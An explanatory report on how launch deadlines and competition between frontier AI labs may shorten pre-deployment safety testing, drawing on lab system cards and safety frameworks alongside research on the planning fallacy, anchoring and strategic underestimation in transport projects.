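# How competitive pressure distorts AI labs' estimates of the time and cost of safety work

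## What does a lab estimate when it plans the safety work for a release?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing a new model or using it widely inside the company, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. This testing, called pre-deployment evaluation, takes days, staff and computing power, and the lab has to decide how much of each to allot. It could list the tests, estimate how long each will take and add up the estimates, or its managers could choose a launch date with rivals in mind and cut the testing to fit.

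Outsiders mostly rely on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which abilities it tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found.

### One release, step by step

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the safety work in some detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, is a better source on who decided what.

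Testing starts before training ends. Engineers save snapshots, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and specialist teams test several of them. Some are "helpful-only" versions without safety training, because testers can't measure what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic counted the best score any of them reached.

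The internal tests vary greatly in how long they take. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, gives the model up to six hours to turn each of 869 known software vulnerabilities into a working attack. If every attempt took the full six hours, the benchmark would take 217 days run one attempt at a time, or six hours with enough machines to run them all at once. A lab can therefore shorten automated tests by using more computing power. That doesn't work for tests that depend on people, because finding and briefing participants and grading their work takes calendar time. For the same model, Anthropic had panels of experts probe its knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. It also paired five biologists with language-model specialists for a 16-hour planning exercise, which independent experts then graded.

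One part of the work, elicitation, has no natural end. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act) as with the standard one. A team that stopped at the standard scaffold would have finished sooner and reported the model as much less capable. The time testing takes therefore depends partly on how sure the lab wants to be.

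A lab also plans for external evaluators, organizations that test its models from outside. One of them, METR, studied how well Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access, during which METR ran a small number of its own tests. METR called the result a preliminary assessment. In practice, the lab sets the evaluation window, which is the time between when testers get access and when their results are due. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that labs give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

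Then the lab adds the safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a two-stage filter against hacking. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and a separate model examines whatever the probe flags. Staff had to build training data for the filter and then attack the filter to see whether it held. Nobody can know how much of this work a model will need until the capability tests are done, so the total is hard for even an honest planner to estimate. In August 2026, for example, after a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it, so the test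 results may have added a large amount of work to the plan.

The last steps are writing the report and deciding what level of protection the model needs. Anthropic publishes a system card alongside each release, so the writing must also be finished by launch. For Opus 4.6, the testing teams summarised their findings in a capability report, which a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, then decided the level of protection.

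Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, gives the same two people the final say on the broader risk reports the company publishes every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

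At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group does the equivalent job. It reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This procedure may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

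At both companies, then, the people responsible for the business also decide whether the safety work is good enough. The published accounts describe how results were judged in more detail than how the work was planned. Anthropic's chapter on the Opus 4.6 release decision identifies who tested, criticised and decided, but it gives no planned number of days and no estimate from the testers of what they needed.

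### Estimate, target and commitment

Suppose a lab's testers say a new model needs 25 days of testing, but the launch plan allows ten. The lab has promised in its safety framework to test every frontier model before release, and on launch day it reports in the system card that it completed its testing.

The 25 days are the testers' estimate of how long the work will take. The ten days are a target, which is how long someone wants it to take, and the promise in the framework is a commitment. The testers ran fewer trials, dropped the study that needed human volunteers, spent less effort on elicitation, and completed what was left. Nobody lied, but a reader of the system card sees only that the lab kept its commitment, and has no way to learn that the estimate and the target were 15 days apart.

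METR's window of ten business days with Mythos 5.1 shows the difficulty. Nobody can judge whether it was generous or too short without knowing how long METR would have chosen.

Labs sometimes draw these distinctions themselves. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its protections, as "not hard commitments", which makes them targets in the sense used here. It also admits that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that staff used the model to debug its own evaluation software and fix issues "under time pressure". This is decent evidence that time pressure affected the testing, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate was wrong, since people can be short of time on a schedule they predicted accurately.

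When a figure for safety work does come out too low, the literature on planning offers three main explanations.

- **Planning fallacy.** This is the tendency to predict that one's own task will take less time than similar tasks have taken. A team that needed five weeks for each of its last three models, and sincerely expects to need three for the next, is probably committing it.
- **Anchoring.** This is the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate, even when the number carries no information. Testers who hear "we launch in ten days" before anyone asks what they need may answer 15, where otherwise they would have answered 25.
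- **Strategic misrepresentation.** This means knowingly understating costs or time, or overstating benefits, to get a plan approved. A manager who believes the testers' 25 days and writes 12 in the proposal, so that the launch keeps its slot, is doing this.

None of these three things happened in the example above. The testers gave an honest estimate of 25, and managers overruled them. That may be a worse decision than any of the three, but it isn't an estimation error, so better forecasting would not fix it. Experiments can show how much target dates lower honest estimates, but not which of these explanations is true of a given lab.

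### What a lab gains by being first

A lab that launches first can, for a while, sell something that nobody else has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Attention works in much the same way. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it could report a lead of about 144 points over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work scored with Elo ratings, as in chess. If OpenAI had released a stronger model the week before, the same score would have put Opus 4.6 in second place. The effect on staff is harder to measure, but skilled researchers have only a few frontier labs to choose from, and some of them probably prefer the one in the lead.

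Extra days of testing have no visible reward, because if they go well, nothing happens. If a lab skips them and something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company, which Bengio and colleagues treat as an ordinary market failure. Labs also have a financial reason to test, since a launch that ends in a scandal or a lawsuit is expensive. But that cost is uncertain and comes later, while a rival's launch may be days away.

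One argument for speed also appeals to people who care about safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but it may still be right, and staff may sincerely believe it. If they do, commercial pressure can shorten a schedule without anyone feeling that they have put money before safety.

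### Telling need from deadline

Since labs rarely publish the testers' own estimates, outsiders have to infer how a schedule came about from things they can observe.

| What to look at | If the work sets the figures | If a date sets the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation windows | Longer for more capable or more novel models | Much the same whatever the model |
| Launch dates | Move when tests are unfinished | Hold, while the list of tests shrinks |
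| Safety budgets | Follow a list of tasks | Follow what other teams leave over |
| A rival's launch is near | Makes no difference | Windows shrink, if competition is the cause |

The last row matters most for the question of competition. A company with no rivals could still plan its testing backwards from a launch date set by a conference, a customer contract or the end of a financial quarter. To show that competition drove the schedule, the testing windows would also need to get shorter when a competitor is about to release.

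This is also the hardest row to check, because rivals keep their dates secret and an outsider must guess what a lab knew or feared when it set the schedule. Launches are also so frequent that one is nearly always near. Between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic alone released at least five other models, judging by the ones it uses for comparison in the September card. The fairest comparison would be between two releases with the same lab, the same tester and the same size of upgrade, only one of which came when a rival's launch was imminent, but there can't be many such pairs.

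The row on launch dates has a different weakness. A lab delays a launch for unfinished tests only if somebody admits they are unfinished, and a team that cuts tests to fit the schedule will always finish on time. A lab that never delays may be excellent at planning, or it may only plan tests that fit the schedule. A delay is more informative, provided the lab had announced the original date and gives a believable reason for moving it.

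Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days where they used to get weeks. Competition is one possible explanation, but short testing windows also have innocent ones.

One such explanation is automation. If machines run most of the tests, a week may now be enough for testing that used to take a month. This explanation holds only where automated tests are still conclusive, and in some of the most important areas they no longer are. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience working with the model. For biological weapons, it considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient. According to Axios, outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they gain less from automation.

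Also, many releases are minor. When a model does not push the frontier and the result is unlikely to change the risk assessment, Anthropic may leave out expensive studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This is sensible, but it means the lab decides which models count as minor. The version number is a poor guide for outsiders. Fable 5.1, for example, sounds like a small update, but Anthropic describes it as advancing the frontier.

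Finally, the testing may have begun on earlier checkpoints, in which case counting only the days between the final version and the launch undercounts the work. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and outside assessors also received early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Counting every day of access can also overstate the work. The blogger miclchen, who collected published access times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, warns that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days to evaluate, and that the checkpoint tested may differ meaningfully from the public model. Given how much the Opus 4.6 snapshots varied, three weeks with an early checkpoint may be less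 useful than one week with the final model.

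## How do target dates and incentives for speed lower honest estimates?

The best evidence on honest underestimates comes from students and software developers, because researchers can ask them how long a job will take and then record how long it took. AI labs rarely publish either figure. People underestimate even when nobody is hurrying them. Rewards for speed make the error worse, as does hearing a number before estimating, although such numbers probably affect estimates less at work than in psychologists' experiments.

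### Underestimates without any pressure

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They reported no experiment of their own, but suggested that plans are too optimistic because planners think through the steps of the job at hand and neglect how long similar jobs took. Each step will probably go well, so the plan looks safe, but the chance that at least one goes wrong can be large. If a test plan has ten steps, for example, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious delay, the chance of at least one serious delay is about 40%.

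In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days, and they took 55.5. They also forecast a date "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could", but those forecasts averaged only 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real error was larger.

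Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. If testers at an AI lab are like these students, they can tell which models need more testing and still underestimate the time for all of them.

The students seem to have believed their predictions, rather than giving low ones to look efficient. To check this, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions, but this made no difference. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.8. They had been 74% sure of meeting their predictions, and they met 37% of them.

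In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting how long a task would take. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about problems that might come up. When the researchers asked about earlier projects that had run late, the students tended to blame outside or temporary causes more for their own delays than for a friend's, which would give them little reason to expect another delay.

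In a fourth study, the bias disappeared among students who had to recall how long similar assignments had taken and then describe how the new one could plausibly take just as long. They predicted an average of 7.0 days and took an average of 7.0. Students who only recalled their past experience were still too optimistic.

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) compared eight studies of tasks that took days or weeks. The average prediction was 26% below the actual time, so the work took about 35% longer than predicted. *A review of surveys on software effort estimation* reports a similar figure for commercial software, with most surveys finding average overruns of 30–40%. But few of those surveys examined the causes closely, so the software figure may include overruns caused by changed requirements and deliberately low bids as well as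 honest mistakes.

### What a deadline does to a prediction

In the second of these student studies, 62 students had an outside deadline for their academic task. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their predictions correlated only weakly with the deadlines (0.23), while their actual finishing times correlated strongly with them (0.82).

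In the think-aloud study, the predictions also followed the deadlines closely (0.87), and the average error was only about a day. Buehler and colleagues note that the think-aloud students stated their deadline before predicting, while the earlier group stated it afterwards. The comparison isn't clean, since the students and tasks also differed, but it suggests that predictions move closer to a date when it comes up first. The students hardly seemed aware of this effect, as only about 15% of the thoughts they spoke aloud were about the deadline.

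Here the deadline probably made the predictions more accurate, because students finish close to their deadlines. If a manager asks testers when they will be done, they can likewise answer accurately by giving the launch date, since pre-deployment testing has to stop by then. But that date is a poor basis for estimating how much time the work needs.

The student studies measured lateness but not whether anyone cut corners to finish on time, as testers with a fixed launch date can.

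### Rewards for speed

Competition also gives people a reason to want the work to be quick. In 1997 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Heather MacDonald tested whether such a wish affects people's predictions. They first surveyed people by telephone about their tax returns. Those who expected a refund, and so had a reason to file early, filed an average of 12 days later than they had predicted, compared with 4 days for those who expected to owe tax. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that both groups filed at about the same time.

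People who get refunds may differ from other taxpayers in many ways, so the researchers followed up with an experiment. Students solved two practice anagrams and then predicted how long another would take. The researchers randomly selected some students to earn money for finishing quickly, and randomly selected some of those to also earn up to $4 for an accurate prediction. The psychologist S. J. Byram ran a similar experiment in which people folded an origami figure. The table gives average times for the anagram and median times for the origami, in minutes, as Brunnermeier and colleagues report them.

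| Task | Reward | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | None | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Anagram | Speed | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Anagram | Speed and accuracy | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Origami | Flat fee | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Origami | Speed | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The reward for speed made people faster, but it shortened their predicted times more than twice as much as their actual times. In the anagram experiment, it cut the average prediction by 2.2 minutes and the average actual time by 1.0. In the origami experiment, it cut the median prediction by 2.8 minutes and the median actual time by 1.0.

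These numbers are rough, partly because Brunnermeier and colleagues read the anagram times for the rewarded groups off a chart. If we use averages instead of medians, the unrewarded origami folders weren't too optimistic, and the reward didn't speed up the folding. But the reward made predictions less accurate by either measure.

Byram paid people in the origami experiment by rank, with $4 for the fastest quarter, $2 for the next, $1 for the third, and nothing for the slowest. Because participants were racing each other, this is the closest of these experiments to competition between labs.

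The reward for accuracy removed the optimism in the anagram experiment, but such rewards have not always worked. MacDonald's master's thesis, *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (1995), reports two similar, earlier anagram experiments. In one of them, a prize for accuracy increased the optimistic bias, mostly because people took longer over the puzzle. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that sports fans predicted wins for their favourite teams much more often than neutral people did, even with large rewards for being right. The fans' answers to follow-up questions strongly suggested that they believed their predictions. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the planning fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating.

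The conflict may arise because the anagram solvers had just finished two practice puzzles. In MacDonald's experiments, people offered a prize for accuracy were more likely to work out their average past time and use it, while people offered a prize for speed were more likely to dismiss their past times and expect to improve. Paying for accuracy may therefore help mainly when people have a recent record to consult.

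### Why would wanting a job to be quick make it seem quick?

Brunnermeier and colleagues answer with a simple model. A person splits a task between today and tomorrow. The discomfort of working rises with the square of the amount done in a day, so the best plan is an even split:

work today = ½ × (work already known + work still expected)

Someone who expects little further work therefore does less today and has to rush tomorrow, but tomorrow looks pleasanter from today. A little optimism does almost no harm, because a slightly uneven split of the work is nearly as comfortable as an even one, yet it already makes tomorrow pleasanter to look forward to. So in this model, the beliefs that make a person happiest over the two days are always too optimistic. In the simplest version, the person expects only a third of the further work that is really likely, or even less if they also enjoy looking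 back on an easy day. A reward for speed makes the error larger by adding another pleasant thing to look forward to.

The exact fraction depends on the model's simplifications and should not be taken literally, but a more direct test supported the general idea. *Motivated Procrastination* (2024) gave people four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length and varied how much room they had to deceive themselves. Those with more room were more optimistic about the work and put more of it off, and their optimism seemed to come from selective memory.

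*Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* gives a less psychological explanation, arguing that many apparently wishful predictions may come from features of the task. One experiment gives this view some support. Participants guessed the time needed for five small jobs, such as buying a stamp or sorting a deck of cards, and on average they overestimated four of them. If people overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones, they may just be guessing close to the length of an average job.

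That can't be the full explanation, because the rewarded and unrewarded groups in the anagram and origami experiments did the same tasks. Byram also asked people how long they would need to assemble a computer stand. Their average estimate was 65.7 minutes six months ahead, when they might never have to build it, and 48.2 minutes just before they had to build it. They took 76.1 minutes on average.

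### A number heard in advance

In the classic anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked them to estimate the percentage itself. Although everyone could see that the number was random, the group that saw a 10 gave a median answer of 25, and the group that saw a 65 gave a median answer of 45.

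The anchoring index measures how strong such a pull is. It divides the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 would mean that their answers moved as far as the anchor did.

Suppose two equally good teams estimate how many days of testing the same AI model needs. One has heard that the launch is in 10 days, and the other that it is in 40. With an index of 0.36, their estimates would differ by 0.36 × 30, or about 11 days. If both would have said 25 days without hearing a date, and early and late dates shift estimates equally, the first team would say about 20 days and the second about 30. This is only an illustration, because the index comes from a trivia question and nobody has measured one for AI testers. With an index of 0.1, the gap would be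 3 days.

Studies of software developers are more relevant than studies that use trivia questions, because developers make estimates as part of their job. Mair and Shepperd (2014) report seven experiments in which 410 participants estimated productivity after seeing either a high or a low figure. Which figure they saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their estimates.

Some of the participants first attended a workshop on biases in judgement. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018), a later paper from the same line of research, reports that the anchor's effect was 1.19 standard deviations without the workshop and 0.72 with it. The workshop mostly helped people who had seen the high productivity figure. That figure was the optimistic one, because higher productivity means less time for the same work, and so it resembles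 a launch date that leaves too little time for testing. This is encouraging for labs, although more than half of the anchor's effect remained.

The wording of a question can also anchor an estimate. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik compared "How much effort is required to complete X?" with "How much can be completed in Y work-hours?". Software professionals who got the second question gave much lower estimates for the same work. A lab asks the second kind of question when it offers an external evaluator ten days and asks what they can do in that time.

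Adding a safety margin doesn't fully solve the problem because, according to Kahneman and Tversky, the padded figure usually stays too close to the original. For example, a team that starts from ten days and adds a generous 30% still plans for only 13 days.

A suggested time frame can also push estimates up. Science Norway reports on a doctoral thesis which found that people misjudge how long a job will take when a boss or customer suggests a time frame that is too short or too long. A lab that allowed far too much time for testing might get inflated estimates back, but competition makes labs less likely to allow that much.

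### Weaker effects in the field

A field experiment by Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad, which Aranda (2011) reviewed in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, is the best reason to doubt that these effects are large in the workplace. The researchers paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Some companies got the original specification, and others got one with a misleading addition, such as a client's unrealistically low idea of the cost. The additions had much smaller effects than similar ones had in the laboratory. Companies probably spend longer on an estimate than laboratory volunteers do, and more people may check it.

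The same two researchers also hired 374 developers for a set of experiments, which Aranda (2012) summarised in *Software development estimation biases*. Irrelevant information affected most kinds of developers they studied, and it had more influence on those who greatly valued their relationships with others. This may matter in a small, close-knit company where everyone knows how badly the others want to launch.

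A launch date also differs from a number on a wheel in that it carries information. Testers who hear "ten days" learn how thorough a job the managers have in mind. Since testing has no natural end, they may reasonably plan a smaller job and correctly estimate how long it will take. To distinguish this from a biased estimate, an experimenter would have to fix the list of tests before mentioning any date.

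Some apparent underestimates are misunderstandings about what an estimate means. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, Aranda (2005) describes an experiment in which software estimators were pulled toward an anchor and were too confident in their figures. Aranda also points out that people mean different things by an estimate. The software consultant Tom DeMarco thought that developers usually give the most optimistic figure that isn't impossible. Researchers usually mean a figure that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a manager planning a launch may want one with an 80% chance of holding. If testers give the most optimistic possible figure and the manager takes it as 80% safe, the schedule will be too short even though nobody has misjudged the work.

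Planning backwards from a date doesn't necessarily make people optimistic. *Backward planning* found that people who started from the finished task and worked back through the steps predicted longer completion times than people who planned forwards. A lab could probably plan backwards from a launch date without harm, as long as the testers are free to conclude that the work can't be finished by then.

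### Do the results apply to AI evaluators?

Evaluators at frontier labs get much more practice at estimating than students writing a thesis. Anthropic released roughly one model a month between February and September 2026, so its testers could learn quickly from bad estimates. Many of the labs' tests are also automated, and it is fairly easy to predict how long a test will run if the lab has used it before. Estimates are more prone to wishful thinking when they cover elicitation, studies with human participants or building new safeguards.

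Practice improves estimates only if people find out how wrong they were. A team that cuts its list of tests to fit the launch date never learns how long the full list would have taken, so it has no overrun to consider when it makes its next estimate. The only figure on record is the time the launch plan allowed, which becomes the anchor for that estimate.

Each new model also gives testers a reason to set past experience aside. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect past cases most when the present one seems unique, and a model with new abilities and safeguards easily seems unique. If the last round of testing ran late because some software broke, the team can tell itself, as the students did, that the cause was temporary, and it may be right about that cause.

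Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds in which people predicted how long a task would take novices, and those with more experience underestimated the time more. A senior evaluator who plans the work of new colleagues, or of outside testers unfamiliar with the lab's systems, could easily make the same mistake. Asking a whole team may not help, because groups are also too optimistic about their own completion times.

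External evaluators might judge a lab's testing plan more soberly than its own staff do. In the last of their five studies, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish. The observers had nothing to gain from the students finishing early, and they predicted later dates than the actual ones. However, Hinds and Byram found that people also underestimate how long others will take, so this advantage isn't certain.

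The experiments also paid only a few dollars, while a successful launch can be worth a great deal to lab staff who own shares. These larger stakes might make wishful thinking stronger. But a harmful release could damage the careers of the people who tested the model, which gives them a reason to ask for more time.

No published study seems to have measured AI evaluators' estimates of how long their own work will take, with or without a launch date. A simple experiment could test whether the date changes their estimates. Researchers could give evaluators the same description of a model and the same list of tests, tell half of them that the launch is in 10 days and the other half that it is in 40, and ask how many days the tests will take.

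## When is a low estimate strategic rather than mistaken?

The students and developers in these experiments mostly seem to have believed their own estimates. Researchers who study railways and tunnels argue that professional planners often know the real cost and write down a lower one, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval. If planners at AI labs do the same, better forecasting won't help, because they already know the real cost.

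### Planners who knew the real cost

In *When Planners Lie With Numbers* (1989), the American transport scholar Martin Wachs wrote that the most effective planner is sometimes one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality". He had interviewed officials, consultants and planners who worked on public transport projects in the United States. They repeatedly said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, according to *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002). One planner kept lowering a project's predicted cost and raising its predicted ridership because a local politician wanted it to go ahead.

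Twenty years later, Wachs (2009), in *Political Aspects of Forecasting*, compared two ways of funding transport. American states get highway money by formula, so they gain little by making a road look cheap, while public transport projects compete for money that the government awards case by case. Forecasters use the same models for both, yet highways go over budget less often and by less. Cost forecasts were too low for 28 of 35 public transport projects Wachs had studied.

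Consultants predicted that the Miami subway would carry 202,000 riders a day, but it carried 36,700. Los Angeles later hired the same firm to make forecasts for its own subway because of the firm's "track record of success". That reason makes sense only if success means getting the line built rather than forecasting accurately.

*A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell, 1992) found similar errors in eight American cities. Changes to the projects' designs couldn't explain the errors, and the grant programmes gave local officials little reason to forecast better.

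### Overruns in 258 projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues wanted to know whether Wachs's small sample was typical. For 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in total, they compared the final construction cost with the budget at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
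| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Costs exceeded the budget in 86% of the projects. The sample includes only projects with usable records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this makes the overruns look smaller than they are, since managers of the worst projects have the most reason to hide their accounts.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that if planners were making honest technical mistakes, they would overestimate about as often as they underestimated, and they would improve with practice. Instead, planners mostly underestimated, and overruns were about as large at the end of the 70-year period as at the start. Optimism could explain the underestimates, but the researchers doubted that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without learning. They concluded that lying was the best explanation,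 though they conceded that they had not conclusively proved it.

The claim about learning is the weakest step. Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo challenged it in a 2003 exchange, which Flyvbjerg (2021) recounts in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. People can fail to learn from past delays by blaming them on outside or temporary causes, as the students in the planning-fallacy studies did.

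After further discussions with Kahneman, Flyvbjerg came to think that both optimism and deception matter. He now expects honest optimism to cause most of the bias in small projects that top managers ignore, and deliberate understatement to cause most of it in big projects they care about. Safety testing is a small part of a frontier model's budget, but it can delay the whole launch, so top managers probably watch it closely.

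### How competition rewards the lowest figure

Suppose two cities propose equally good railways, and one city's planners understate the cost by more. Their railway looks like the better investment, so it gets the funding, and then it goes further over budget than the other would have. Flyvbjerg (2009) argues in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that this is how the worst projects get built.

The evidence comes partly from interviews with people who worked on large British transport projects. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," one said, but it was hard to tell the politicians, who knew that high costs made national funding less likely. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

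Sometimes the low figure is a target rather than an estimate. The architect Jean Nouvel, whom Flyvbjerg quotes, said that French buildings often start with a theoretical budget, which is the sum that politicians have released. In three out of four cases, he said, this sum doesn't correspond to anything in technical terms. A ten-day testing window in a launch plan could likewise start as a target that people gradually come to call an estimate.

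### The case against lying

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject this account. They consider the choice between error and lie a false one because many projects change along the way. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, cost more partly because it gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first budget.

They also object to measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build, when much of the design is still open. They would rather use the budget at contract signing, which comes later and is usually closer to the final cost. Neither objection was new. Simon (1991), a planner at Southern California's transit agency, had already complained that a critical report relied on early, outdated documents and failed to account for changes in scope.

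Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget shows how well builders keep to their contracts, while the budget at the decision to build shows what the decision-makers knew when they approved the project. The researchers accept that changes in scope cause overruns, but argue that planners see such changes in project after project and could allow for them.

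Both sides cited Australian data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited the Grattan Institute, a think tank that measured mainly from the award of contracts and found overruns in only 34% of the projects in its main dataset. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the institute had discarded 56 projects with very large overruns, and that 55 of 58 projects in one of Love's own earlier studies had gone over budget, even when measured from the contract. The next year, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport also rests on flawed methods.

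Flyvbjerg's side has the better argument about baselines, at least for judging decisions. We can tell whether a lab's chief executive had good information when choosing a launch date by comparing that day's estimate of testing time with the time testing needed.

The critics have a stronger case about motives. If tests reveal a dangerous hacking ability that nobody expected, the lab needs new safeguards, and even an honest estimate will be too low. But if most new models bring some such surprise, a plan that leaves no time for one is bad and possibly dishonest.

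### What would prove misrepresentation?

The case that a low estimate was strategic would be strong if the planner privately held a higher one and if the planner, or someone the planner wanted to please, stood to gain from the difference. The British planner's remark describes both conditions, because planners knew the real costs and knew that admitting them could lose the funding.

One-sided errors don't show that a low estimate was strategic, even when the errors match the forecaster's financial incentives. Wachs's comparison of highways and public transport is good evidence that incentives affect forecasts, but the anagram experiment suggests that an incentive can lower a sincere estimate too.

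A gap between the private and reported figures isn't enough to show that an estimate is strategic either, since the tester may have thought that the manager wanted the best case. If the manager knows that "ten days" means "whatever we can do in ten days", the tester hasn't misled the manager, although the figure may mislead later readers of the plan.

The best evidence that a lab's low estimate was strategic would be an estimate that testers wrote down before they heard the launch date, together with the figure in the launch proposal and the messages sent in between. Staff complaints about a rushed launch, such as those about OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, are evidence of pressure, but they don't show that anyone reported a false estimate.

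Outsiders will rarely get direct proof that a low estimate was strategic. Even Wachs, who persuaded planners to talk, acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. People who have lied about an estimate seldom admit it, so a lack of confessions is only weak evidence that the estimate was honest.

### How honest estimates can still produce a short plan

Suppose a lab asks five teams how long a set of tests will take, and the manager picks the lowest estimate. Each team would need 30 days. Their estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 8 days, so about two thirds of such estimates fall between 22 and 38 days.

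If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the true figure:

30 − 1.163 × 8 ≈ 20.7 days

The plan is therefore about nine days too short on average, although no team was biased and nobody lied. There is only about a 3% chance that all five teams overestimate, which is the only case in which the plan is long enough. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who made the biggest mistake.

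Asking more teams makes the problem worse. The lowest of two estimates averages 25.5 days, and the lowest of ten averages 17.7. If the manager used the median of the five estimates instead, the plan would average 30 days.

In practice, some teams are faster than others. Suppose the time teams actually need also varies, with a standard deviation of 8 days around 30. The lowest of five estimates then averages 16.8 days, and the team that gave it needs 23.4 days on average. The manager has probably found a fast team, but the plan is still more than six days short.

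A manager who hears several opinions on how long safety testing will take and remembers the one that fits the launch plan is acting much like someone who picks the lowest bid in an auction, though labs probably don't hold actual auctions for safety testing very often. Competition between labs can also favor a low estimate without anyone choosing it. If five labs start testing similar models on the same day, each needs 30 days, and each stops when it sincerely thinks it has done enough, the first to launch will have tested for about 21 days on average. Its rivals may then feel pressure to match it.

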